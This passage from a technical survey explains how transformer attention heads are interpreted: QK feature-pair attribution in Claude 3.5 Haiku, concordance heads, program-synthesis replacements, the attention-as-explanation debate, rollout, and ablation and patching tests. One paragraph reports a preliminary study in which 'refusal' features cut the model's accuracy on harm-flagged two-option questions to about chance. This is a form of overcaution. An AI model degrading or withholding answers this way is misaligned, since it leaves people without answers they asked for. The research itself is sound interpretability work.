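x_i = Σ_a f_a(i) u_a + c + e_i

Here u_a is the direction of feature a, f_a(i) is its activation at position i, c is a constant bias, and e_i is the error, the part of the vector that the autoencoder misses. Substituting this for both vectors gives

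s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) M_ab f_b(j) + terms containing a bias or an error

where M_ab = u_aᵀ W_QK u_b / √d. M_ab measures how well the head matches feature a in the query with feature b in the key. It is the same for every text, and the text determines only which features are active. (With rotary embeddings, M_ab also depends on the distance between the two positions.) If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 pairs, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

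In the toy head from the first section, "Sally" had a score of 4. Suppose that two features are active at the last "Aunt" and two at "Sally", with these invented activations and matches:

| | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (1.5) | Key: first name (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: aunt or uncle (2) | 2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4 | 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Query: a name comes next (1) | 1 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 | 1 × 1.0 × 1 = 1.0 |

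The four pairs add up to 3.9, and the bias and error terms contribute the remaining 0.1. Judging by the largest pair, the head seems to mainly match aunts with the names of aunts. Researchers can test this by deleting the key feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. If the 0.1 stays the same, the score should fall by 2.7, from 4.0 to 1.3, and Sally's weight should fall from 0.88 to 0.33.

Large models have too many heads to explain them all, so Kamath and colleagues first look for the ones that matter on a given prompt. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i one layer later, a head's contribution is

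f_s(j) f_t(i) × (u_tᵀ W_OV u_s) × A_ij

A head's loading is large only if the head attends to the source position and its OV circuit turns the source feature into something close to the target feature. The calculation covers only neighbouring layers because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features.

### What heads match in Claude 3.5 Haiku

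In the real Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" to the second "Aunt" matched that "Aunt" both with names in general and with names of aunts or uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested the second kind of match by steering, which here meant scaling the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" up and down. They steered only inside the QK circuits of the chosen heads, so the OV circuits still had the original content to copy. When they removed the features, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead of "Sally".

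They had to steer roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads compensate by attending to it. Consistent with this, when they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many.

The earlier step, in which "Sally" picks up the information that "Aunt" came before it, also relied on content. The attention scores came mostly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding name" features in the key, which respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." In a textbook previous-token head, by contrast, position alone determines the match. Position presumably matters here too, since a text may mention several people with titles, but Kamath and colleagues left that question open.

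A second prompt replaces Aunt Sally with Aunt Mary Sue and breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model completes it with "Sue", and two matches contribute to the score independently:

- "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key
- "name of aunt/uncle" in the query with the same feature in the key

The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", were weak, so the head can't be comparing the two positions along a single direction. If it were, each entry in the table of pairs would be a query number times a key number, and the product of the two diagonal entries would equal the product of the other two. Strong diagonal entries with weak cross terms therefore require a matrix of rank at least 2. This account is simplified, because the query-side bias also interacted with general name features, which makes these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query contains.

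The query can also determine which relation the model applies. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand" (big). A limited set of heads converts "small" features into "large" ones. Inhibiting the "opposite" features in these heads' queries made the model predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

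A head can attend to a token because of something the model has already computed about it, such as whether it belongs to the correct answer. Given a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, the model answers "B", for 1945. A "correct answer" feature is active at the tokens of that option. Certain heads attend there because this feature matches a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. It also interacts with the query bias, so these heads attend to correct answers to some extent in any context. Kamath and colleagues changed the model's choice by suppressing the "correct answer" feature at option B and adding it at one of the others. They couldn't fully explain how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the relevant inputs from other positions.

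Some pairs of query and key features lower the attention score. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a preliminary study of 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a preceding statement suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. "Harm detection" features in the keys interacted negatively with "refusal" features in the queries, which reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature in the query raised accuracy to 93%.

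### Heads that attend on agreement or on conflict

Attention weights can also carry the result of a comparison. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and asked whether it is red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question. They found no clear evidence of that. Instead, two groups of heads attended from the colour word to "banana":

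| Heads | "yellow" and "banana" | "red" and "banana" | What they write at the colour word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | raises the score | lowers the score | plausible property |
| Discordance heads | lowers the score | raises the score | discordant statement |

Both groups read much the same features at "banana" in both versions of the question, but the versions differed in which group attended there. A test that measured only the content available for copying would have missed this difference.

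In the yellow version, Kamath and colleagues steered the query by adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of one of these heads could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that one conflict is enough to reject it.

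The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". At "23", a feature for numbers that go up in steps of five matched "5" and conflicted with "6". This fits a general pattern in the weights, where the eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. It is unclear how many kinds of agreement these heads can check.

### A head that avoids a country's own cities

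A head with a negative match can attend to words that don't belong with the current one. Luger and colleagues found such a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku while using HeadVis. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing for. In a sentence they wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. The words it attended to most strongly had suggested a head that links related names, since nearly all were places, with some people and sports teams.

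A further test used 185 generated sentences, each listing five cities and stating that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the four cities in that country.

Which position a head attends to depends on its query and key vectors. Luger and colleagues took the head's queries for many countries and its keys for many cities, and subtracted each group's average. A country's query then had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, before W_Q and W_K are applied, a country and its own cities had an average cosine of +0.17, so these matrices turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

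The foreign city therefore gets the most weight because the other four cities' scores are lowered, not because it has a special match with the country. Suppose that being a place raises every city's score by 3 and belonging to the named country lowers it by 3. The foreign city then scores 3 and the others 0, so it gets 20 times as much weight as each of them and 83% of the five cities' total weight. Someone who examined only the foreign city's score would find a general match between places and miss the suppression.

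In ordinary text, the rule was much harder to see. Some passages that strongly activated the head weren't about places, and others mentioned only places from the same region. One puzzling case was the Zambia passage described earlier, in which the head attended from "Ivory" to the word "a". The largest term in the attention score paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with the Zambia feature that an earlier head had written at "a".

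| Country in the passage | Its weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka (Zambia's capital) | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

These substitutions fit the rule, since places in Zambia gave "a" little weight and places in most other countries gave it more. But the median of 0.27 is far below 0.87, so a mismatch of countries can't fully explain the result. The roles also differ from those in the test sentences, because here the name that doesn't belong is in the query. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

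### One head, several jobs

A head's score is a sum over feature pairs, so nothing requires the pairs to have a common theme. If one group of features is active only in dates and another only at line breaks, the head can match each group in its own way. Luger and colleagues found an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviours:

- Years: the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
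- Long words: it splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the second part to the first.
- Line breaks: the head attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model compute the width of a line.

Earlier research had studied only the line breaks. Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to check that the three behaviours differ inside the head. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Such plots can mislead because a direction with a lot of variation may not affect the score, but together with the clear token patterns they are good evidence that the behaviours differ. The three behaviours covered most of the examples the team examined.

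When Luger and colleagues substituted different years into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the feature pairs had suggested a match between "1" and any three-digit ending. Neither the heat maps nor the feature pairs had revealed this cut-off, because an attribution explains a single attention score without predicting the scores for other years.

Conversely, a narrow test can make a general rule look specific. Luger and colleagues took a head that selects multiple-choice answers and examined it on ordinary text. They found no multiple-choice questions among the passages that activated it most, which included a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In each, the key feature marked some content as relevant, the query feature indicated that the model was about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied it. In multiple-choice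 questions, the relevant content was the correct answer.

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. This suggests a single behaviour rather than several separate ones with a similar form, although the features differed in each case. Luger and colleagues also projected the "correct answer" feature through the key matrix, W_K, and found that various features for relevant content ended up nearby. These features were almost perpendicular to it in the residual stream, which suggests that W_K extracts something they share. In the head with three jobs, by contrast, the nearest neighbours of a year feature were all about years.

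Luger and colleagues lean towards a single rule for the answer-selection head but aren't fully convinced, partly because they lack a description precise enough to test on every passage. Other researchers can now examine heads this way with a tool that covers more than 36,000 of them in 37 models, as Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

### From scores to weights

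The main limit of QK attribution, as mentioned earlier, is that it doesn't explain how the scores in a row compete. The ratio of two weights depends on the difference between their scores, which we can also split into feature pairs:

s_ij − s_ik = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) M_ab (f_b(j) − f_b(k)) + differences in the bias and error terms

Suppose the toy text also mentions a neighbour called Betty, whose position has the "first name" feature but not the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature. The score for "Betty" is 0.2 + 1.0, plus the same 0.1 for bias and error, or 1.3. The feature pairs that include "first name" help explain why the head attends to "Sally" more than to "was", but they cancel when we compare "Sally" with "Betty". "Sally" scores 2.7 higher than "Betty" entirely because of the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature. The feature pairs that explain a weight therefore depend on which position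 we compare it with.

Kamath and colleagues can compute the feature pairs, including negative ones, for every position, but finding the important competitors still takes manual inspection. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could use competition to set priorities. If names score 8, pronouns 4 and everything else 0, a name gets about 55 times the weight of a pronoun, but in a short text without names, the pronoun gets most of the weight. The pronoun scores 4 whether or not the text contains a name, so its feature pairs can't explain the difference. We don't know how often heads work like this.

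*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ACC++ that includes the softmax directly. The method starts with one head that attends from one position to another. It splits the residual stream into the contributions of the embedding and the earlier heads and MLPs. It also splits W_QK into up to 64 pairs of directions (for a head of width 64), using the same singular value decomposition that Merullo and colleagues applied to W_OV.

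Each combination of an earlier component and a direction is a candidate signal. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, this gives more than 9,000 candidates on the query side alone. The method then works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the weight A_ij, using the whole row.
2. Remove the candidate with the largest contribution and recompute the softmax.
3. Repeat until A_ij falls below a threshold, and keep the removed candidates as the signals that caused the head to attend there.
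4. Do the same for the earlier heads that produced those signals.

The result is a circuit for a single prompt. It needs only one ordinary run of the model, with no autoencoder and no second prompt for comparison. The earlier version of the method, by Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, used a linear substitute for the softmax, which let in many components that the head's choice didn't depend on. On prompts in which the model has to choose between two names, the new circuits have far fewer connections:

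| Model | Connections, earlier version | Connections, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

For the last column, a language model wrote a short description of each signal from passages where the signal was strong. A second model then judged whether the description fitted those passages and some random ones. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if the description fitted those passages significantly more often than the random ones. This test is easy to pass because even a vague description can succeed, yet most signals in the largest model failed it.

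Tracing one prompt at a time reveals differences that an average over prompts would hide. One of GPT-2's name mover heads attends to the correct name whether it comes first or second in the pair, but relies on different signals in each case. In a prompt about Jack and Kelly in which Jack gives something away, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover's query matches that mark. When the correct name comes first, the match relies on more general signs of parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names.

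Franco and colleagues choose the threshold in ACC++ by a rule of thumb, and removing the largest candidates first doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. When a signal comes from an MLP, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the MLP to produce it.

### Replacing heads with programs

Another approach is to test whether a short program can predict the weights from the text, without using queries and keys. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), Hayes, Li and Andreas gave a language model examples of a head's largest weights on simple children's stories and had it write a Python function to reproduce the head's attention matrix. The function could use standard language tools, for example to find parts of speech. Generating programs for every head in four models cost about $150.

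They scored each program by its overlap with the real matrix:

overlap = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

Here Â is the program's prediction, and both sums run over the whole matrix. Since every row of both matrices sums to 1, a program that puts a share m of the weight in the right place scores m / (2 − m). For the toy head's last row, a program that always picks "Sally" has m = 0.88 and scores 0.79. A score of 0.7 means about 82% of the weight is in the right place.

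For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the best program was one written for a different head. The main text reports that using the best available program for each head gave average scores of 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An appendix gives lower averages of 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. BERT's two-way attention was much harder to reproduce.

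A simple program can overlap highly with a head's attention pattern, because many heads put most of their weight on the first token. If a head gives that token a weight of 0.9 in every row, a program that always attends to the first token scores 0.82 without explaining when the head attends elsewhere. Programs of this kind fitted a substantial share of the heads in GPT-2. So the overlap score alone can't establish that a program captures a head's function.

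Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with some heads' attention weights supplied by programs, while each head's own OV circuit still determined what to copy. Replacing the weights in a quarter of the heads, starting with those the programs fit best, raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. With programs from the wrong category, replacing them in only 5 to 10% of heads raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, so copying from the wrong positions was very damaging.

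A stricter test compares replacing heads with programs to deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and the Llama model, replacement gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two gave the same perplexity until about a quarter of the heads were gone, probably because the first heads replaced were mostly attention sinks and did little. Accuracy on question-answering tests held up with 30 to 40% of heads replaced, but in GPT-2, deleting those heads gave almost the same accuracy until about half were gone. The perplexity results are therefore better evidence for the programs than the question-answering results.

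The advantage of programs over feature pairs is that they predict the whole row of weights, including how positions compete within it. But they describe which texts lead to which weights, not how the head computes them. Even with the best program, a substantial share of heads scored below 0.6.

### Learning features for queries and keys

The features in QK attribution come from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the residual stream, so a single property that matters to a head may be spread across many of them. Learning separate features for the queries and the keys doesn't solve this on its own. *Decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, a LessWrong post, points out that this would identify the concepts involved but not how they interact to produce a score.

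In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (2026), nuppal therefore trains the two sets of features together, so that they reproduce the attention of all the heads in a layer of GPT-2. For one head, the approximate query, key and score are

q̂_i = b_Q + Σ_a f_a(i) u_a

k̂_j = b_K + Σ_b g_b(j) w_b

ŝ_ij = q̂_i · k̂_j / 8

The activations f and g come from the normalised residual stream, and 8 is the square root of the head's width. All the heads in a layer share these activations, but each head has its own vectors u and w, so one feature can affect several heads in different ways. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, with more in later layers. This gives 100 to 400 pairs for each score, few enough for a person to look through. A substitute can produce the right weights through a different computation from the original head's, so a feature pair found this way still needs to be tested in the unmodified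 model.

We may also be able to divide queries and keys into a few larger parts instead of many small features. The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds low-rank subspaces of the queries and keys that correspond to interpretable properties. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, it found subspaces for semantic categories and for binding, which links items that belong together in a text. A score is linear in the query, so splitting the query into such subspaces also splits the score.

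### Obstacles to a full decomposition

None of these methods divides an attention layer into a complete set of parts that each do one thing. Transcoders partly solve this problem for MLP layers by replacing the layer with a larger set of simple units that are mostly easier to interpret. Luger and colleagues would like something similar for attention, where each unit would resemble a head with a single behaviour, so the head with three behaviours would become three units. Nobody has yet shown that such a split reproduces the original head's output.

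Some behaviours may also be spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone. This can happen in small artificial models, but Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model. If such cases are common, explaining heads one at a time will miss them, even if it explains each score well.

Rank is a harder problem, because it could remain even after researchers have found the right units. A transcoder unit always writes a multiple of one fixed vector, but a copying head has to write something different for each token it copies, and its QK circuit may compare the query and key along dozens of directions. Several existing methods break the OV circuit into single directions, which splits one simple behaviour, such as copying the attended token, into many features. They also leave the QK circuits at high rank. Researchers have interpreted objects of about two to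 six dimensions, and many units of attention may be that small, but the answer-selection head may be larger. If it follows a single rule, that rule covers many kinds of relevant content, and Luger and colleagues suspect that the rule can't be reduced to a few directions.

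## Does a large weight show that a token mattered to the output?

A large attention weight shows which position a head reads from, but the output may hardly depend on the information there. To show that a token mattered, researchers have to change the weight or that information and see whether the prediction changes too. Three papers from 2019 ran such tests and reached different conclusions about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

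### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give different predictions. Most of their models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors. The tasks included classifying film reviews, detecting diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

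"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) ranks the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (how quickly the prediction changes with the word's input, holding the attention weights fixed), and by how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. It compares the attention ranking with the other two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention weights had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with word removal. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the τ with gradients rose to about 0.65.

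They then kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. For each text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was the records of patients whom the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few words decide those cases.

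Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether large attention weights matter to the output by erasing weights in models that sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. They set the largest weight in the final attention layer to 0, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and then did the same with a randomly chosen other weight for comparison. Erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more. But in recurrent models that attend over sentences, for about 84 to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted class.

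They also erased weights one after another until the model's predicted class changed. Erasing the largest weights first often took more erasures than erasing the weights with the largest gradients first. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures for over half the texts. In models without an encoder, the two orders needed about the same number, or ordering by weight needed fewer.

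Both papers suspect that the encoder is responsible, because it spreads information about each word over many positions. In the extreme case, every position has the same value v, and the weights make no difference at all:

Σ_j A_ij v = v, whatever the weights, because they sum to 1

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had invented new weights for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Jain and Wallace also had many sets of weights to choose from, because the model reduces the 179 weights of an average IMDb review to one number, and many combinations give the same answer.

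"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention. On one news dataset, a model with uniform weights had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases and false alarms) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights. Finding alternative weights that work on such a task proves little, so the paper dropped both news datasets.

Next, they trained a second model to match the first model's predictions with different weights, by minimising

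difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights

where λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. On IMDb, one such model had an F1 of 0.905, about the same as the original, even though its weights were very different (0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.69). Alternative weights are therefore possible in a trained model. But for the same change in predictions, the weights generally couldn't move as far as in the text-by-text search.

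Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed weights to a simple network that processes each word on its own, to see whether the weights picked out useful words. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
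| Alternative BiLSTM model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful on all four tasks. On both review tasks, the alternative weights were worse than uniform ones. So the original weights identify informative words, but this doesn't show that the original model's prediction depended on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which match what the model did. They agree that because alternative weights exist, researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation.

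None of these experiments used a transformer, and Serrano and Smith list multi-head attention and self-attention among the things they didn't test, so their percentages don't apply to transformers. A language model also has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, so a small change in its logits can change the top token more easily than it can change the top class in a model with five classes. But weights can mislead in a transformer for the same reason, since its earlier layers mix information between positions much as the BiLSTM did.

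### What weights leave out in a deep model

By the later layers of a transformer, a position may hold content that has nothing to do with its own token, as the word "a" did in the Zambia passage. The weight also doesn't include the length or direction of the vector the head writes. A later head can cancel what the head wrote, or several heads can write the same thing, so that no single one is necessary.

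Heads can also form chains through their values. Suppose that a head in layer 1 copies content from position k to position j, and a head in layer 2 copies it on from j to i. Ignoring the normalising step, the part of the second head's output that came through the first is

Σ_k (A²A¹)_ik W²_OV W¹_OV x_k, where (A²A¹)_ik = Σ_j A²_ij A¹_jk

The pair of heads acts like a single "virtual head" with attention matrix A²A¹ and OV matrix W²_OV W¹_OV, where the superscripts refer to the layers. A heat map of either head alone doesn't show the virtual head's weights.

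Take the three tokens "Aunt Sally was", with these rows:

| Row | Aunt | Sally | was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, Aunt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, Sally | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, was | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, was | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In layer 2, "was" gives "Sally" a weight of 0.8 and "Aunt" a weight of 0.1. But the virtual head gives "Aunt" a weight of 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.84, mostly through "Sally". If the second head's value matrix reads what the first head wrote at "Sally", then "Aunt" may matter more than "Sally".

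The number of possible virtual heads grows quickly. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads but 9,504 possible two-step virtual heads, since it has 66 pairs of layers and 144 combinations of heads for each pair. Most of these may do nothing, because the second head doesn't read the directions the first one writes to.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace weights back to the input tokens through all the layers at once. Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer, then averages the result with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual stream's direct path from a position to itself. It then multiplies the layers together:

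Â = ½ A + ½ I

rollout = Â^L ⋯ Â² Â¹

For two layers, multiplying this out gives

rollout = ¼ (I + A¹ + A² + A²A¹)

Rollout therefore gives equal shares to the route that bypasses both layers, the route through each layer alone, and the route through both. If each layer of the example has just one head, the row for "was" comes out as follows:

| Source | Layer 2 weight | Virtual head | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
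| Aunt | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.285 |
| Sally | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| was | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.440 |

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. In the first layer, the raw weights did better, at 0.69 against 0.32 for rollout. On DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, they compared both with gradients, and the correlations were very low, at 0.09 for the last layer's weights and 0.13 for rollout.

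Attention flow, an alternative to rollout, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the most that could flow from an input token to a later position. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer of the verb model, but it takes far more computation on long texts.

Rollout has the same limitation as a heat map because it uses only the weights. Its fixed half-and-half split also doesn't account for how much each head writes compared with what the residual stream already holds. Attention sinks make this worse. Suppose that every position after the first gives the first token an average weight of 0.9 in each of 12 layers. Each layer then multiplies the share credited to other tokens by 0.55, which leaves less than 0.001 after all 12 layers. Rollout would credit the first token with over 99.9% of the content, although the heads may have copied almost nothing from it.

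With more layers, the rows of a rollout matrix may also become alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

κ = ½ max over i, k of Σ_j |R_ij − R_kj|

If κ is 0, all rows of the rollout matrix R are identical, and rollout can't show that different positions drew on different sources. In transformers that predict a person's age from blood measurements and similar data, κ fell with depth. The rollout scores agreed with a gradient-based attribution method on some of the top variables but only weakly on the full ranking. Both methods estimate importance, so comparing them doesn't establish which was right.

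A causal mask makes this worse. The first position can attend only to itself, so its rollout row is always 1 for the first token and 0 for the rest. If all rows become identical, they must match this row and put all their weight on the first token. Abnar and Zuidema used a model without a causal mask, and warned that rollout would be biased towards early tokens in a model with one.

*AtMan* (2023) compared rollout on a generative model with its own method, which perturbs the attention that tokens receive and measures how the output changes. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the perturbation method. When the input included images, rollout assigned most of its score to the last two image patches, perhaps because of the mask.

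Rollout also can't explain why a model preferred one answer to another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that, in image classifiers, rollout produces the same scores regardless of which class has the highest logit. In a language model, it would give the same explanation for "Sally" as for any other next token.

### Testing what a head contributes

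Causal questions about a head call for more than its weights. Researchers usually start with its direct contribution to a logit. If u_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, and ρ is the factor by which the final normalising step divides the stream, this contribution is

u_t · (W_O r_i) / ρ = Σ_j A_ij (u_t · W_OV x_j) / ρ

The right-hand side splits the head's contribution to the logit by source position. In the toy head from the first section, W_O turns the result (1.76, 0.07) into (0, 1.76, 0.07). If u_t for "Sally" is (0, 1, 0) and ρ is 1, the head adds 1.76 to the logit of "Sally", all of it from the position of "Sally". The calculation changes nothing in the model, and it leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

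Ablating a head measures its total effect on the model's output, direct and indirect. Researchers replace the head's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation), then let the rest of the model run as usual. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that using the average reduces the risk of giving later layers an input that never occurs in normal use. Ablating a whole head shows whether the model's output depends on that head for a given text, but not which token the head had to read.

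To test a single token, researchers can block one edge, meaning the link from one position to another in a given head. There are two ways to do this. Masking "Sally" before the softmax, as in the first section, lets the other tokens share the freed weight and gives the toy head a result of about (0, 0.60). The alternative is to set the weight to 0 after the softmax and leave the others alone, which gives about (0, 0.07). The two results are related by

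masked result = (r_i − A_ij v_j) / (1 − A_ij)

The numerator is the result of zeroing the weight after the softmax. Dividing it by 1 − A_ij, here 0.12, makes every other token's contribution about eight times larger. Serrano and Smith's erase-and-rescale method is the same as masking, because rescaling the remaining weights gives the weights the softmax would produce without that token.

Zeroing the weight after the softmax measures how much the content from "Sally" contributed to the actual output. Masking shows what the head would output if it couldn't attend to "Sally", including the effect of the extra weight on the two "Aunt" tokens. The two results are nearly the same for a token with a weight of 0.01, but they can differ a lot for a token that holds most of the weight in its row. A sink reduces the difference by absorbing the freed weight. If BOS scores 6 and "Sally" scores 9, the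 second component of the result is 0.011 with masking and 0.0005 with zeroing, both negligible next to the 1.90 that "Sally" had contributed to the first component.

Researchers can also patch the weights and the values separately, taking either from a second prompt. Suppose the second prompt has "Betty" in place of "Sally", with a value of (0, 2), and nothing marks Betty as an aunt. The other tokens' values stay the same. The head then has no good match, and the last row of its weights is 0.119, 0.322, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.322.

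| Change to the toy head | Result |
|---|---|
| None | (1.76, 0.07) |
| Zero ablation of the head | (0, 0) |
| Mask "Sally" before the softmax | (0, 0.60) |
| Zero the weight on "Sally" after the softmax | (0, 0.07) |
| Weights from the second prompt | (0.24, 0.53) |
| Values from the second prompt | (0, 1.83) |
| Both from the second prompt | (0, 0.76) |

Patching a head's attention weights tests whether the positions it read from affected the output, and patching its values tests whether the information at those positions did. The result is easier to interpret than an ablation if the patch comes from a second prompt that differs in only one respect. Gao and Gao patched values this way in the swapped-label experiment described earlier to show that the heads copied labels. The effects of the two patches needn't add up to the effect of patching both together, because the head multiplies weights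 by values.

### Blocking attention while a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, masked attention edges to find out how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The last position has to combine the subject, "Beats Music", with the relation, "is owned by". Only attention can bring information about the subject to that position, so blocking the edges that carry it should make the model less likely to predict "Apple".

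The study tested two older models, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Each model was tested on about 1,200 sentences that it had completed correctly. The researchers stopped the last position from attending to either the subject tokens or the other tokens before it. They did this in every head of several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), because the same content can pass through the layers on either side of a single blocked layer, so blocking only one might miss the effect.

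Blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. The last position therefore seems to collect the relation first and the subject afterwards. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the sentence.

Geva and colleagues then examined what information the subject's last token holds by the time the last position attends to it. They projected its residual stream onto the vocabulary and checked how many of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, the share approached 50%. Setting the output of early MLP layers to zero at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. So the MLPs add most of the facts about the subject at its own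 position, before attention copies anything to the last position.

To see when the answer reaches the last position, they checked whether any attention layer's output there favoured the final answer over every other token. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the sentences. They repeated the test with different edges blocked:

| Positions that the last position can't attend to | Attention output favours the answer |
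|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Last subject token | 37.7% |
| All subject tokens | 30.2% |
| All tokens outside the subject | 31.5% |
| All except the last subject token and the last position | 44.4% |
| All except the first position | 0% |

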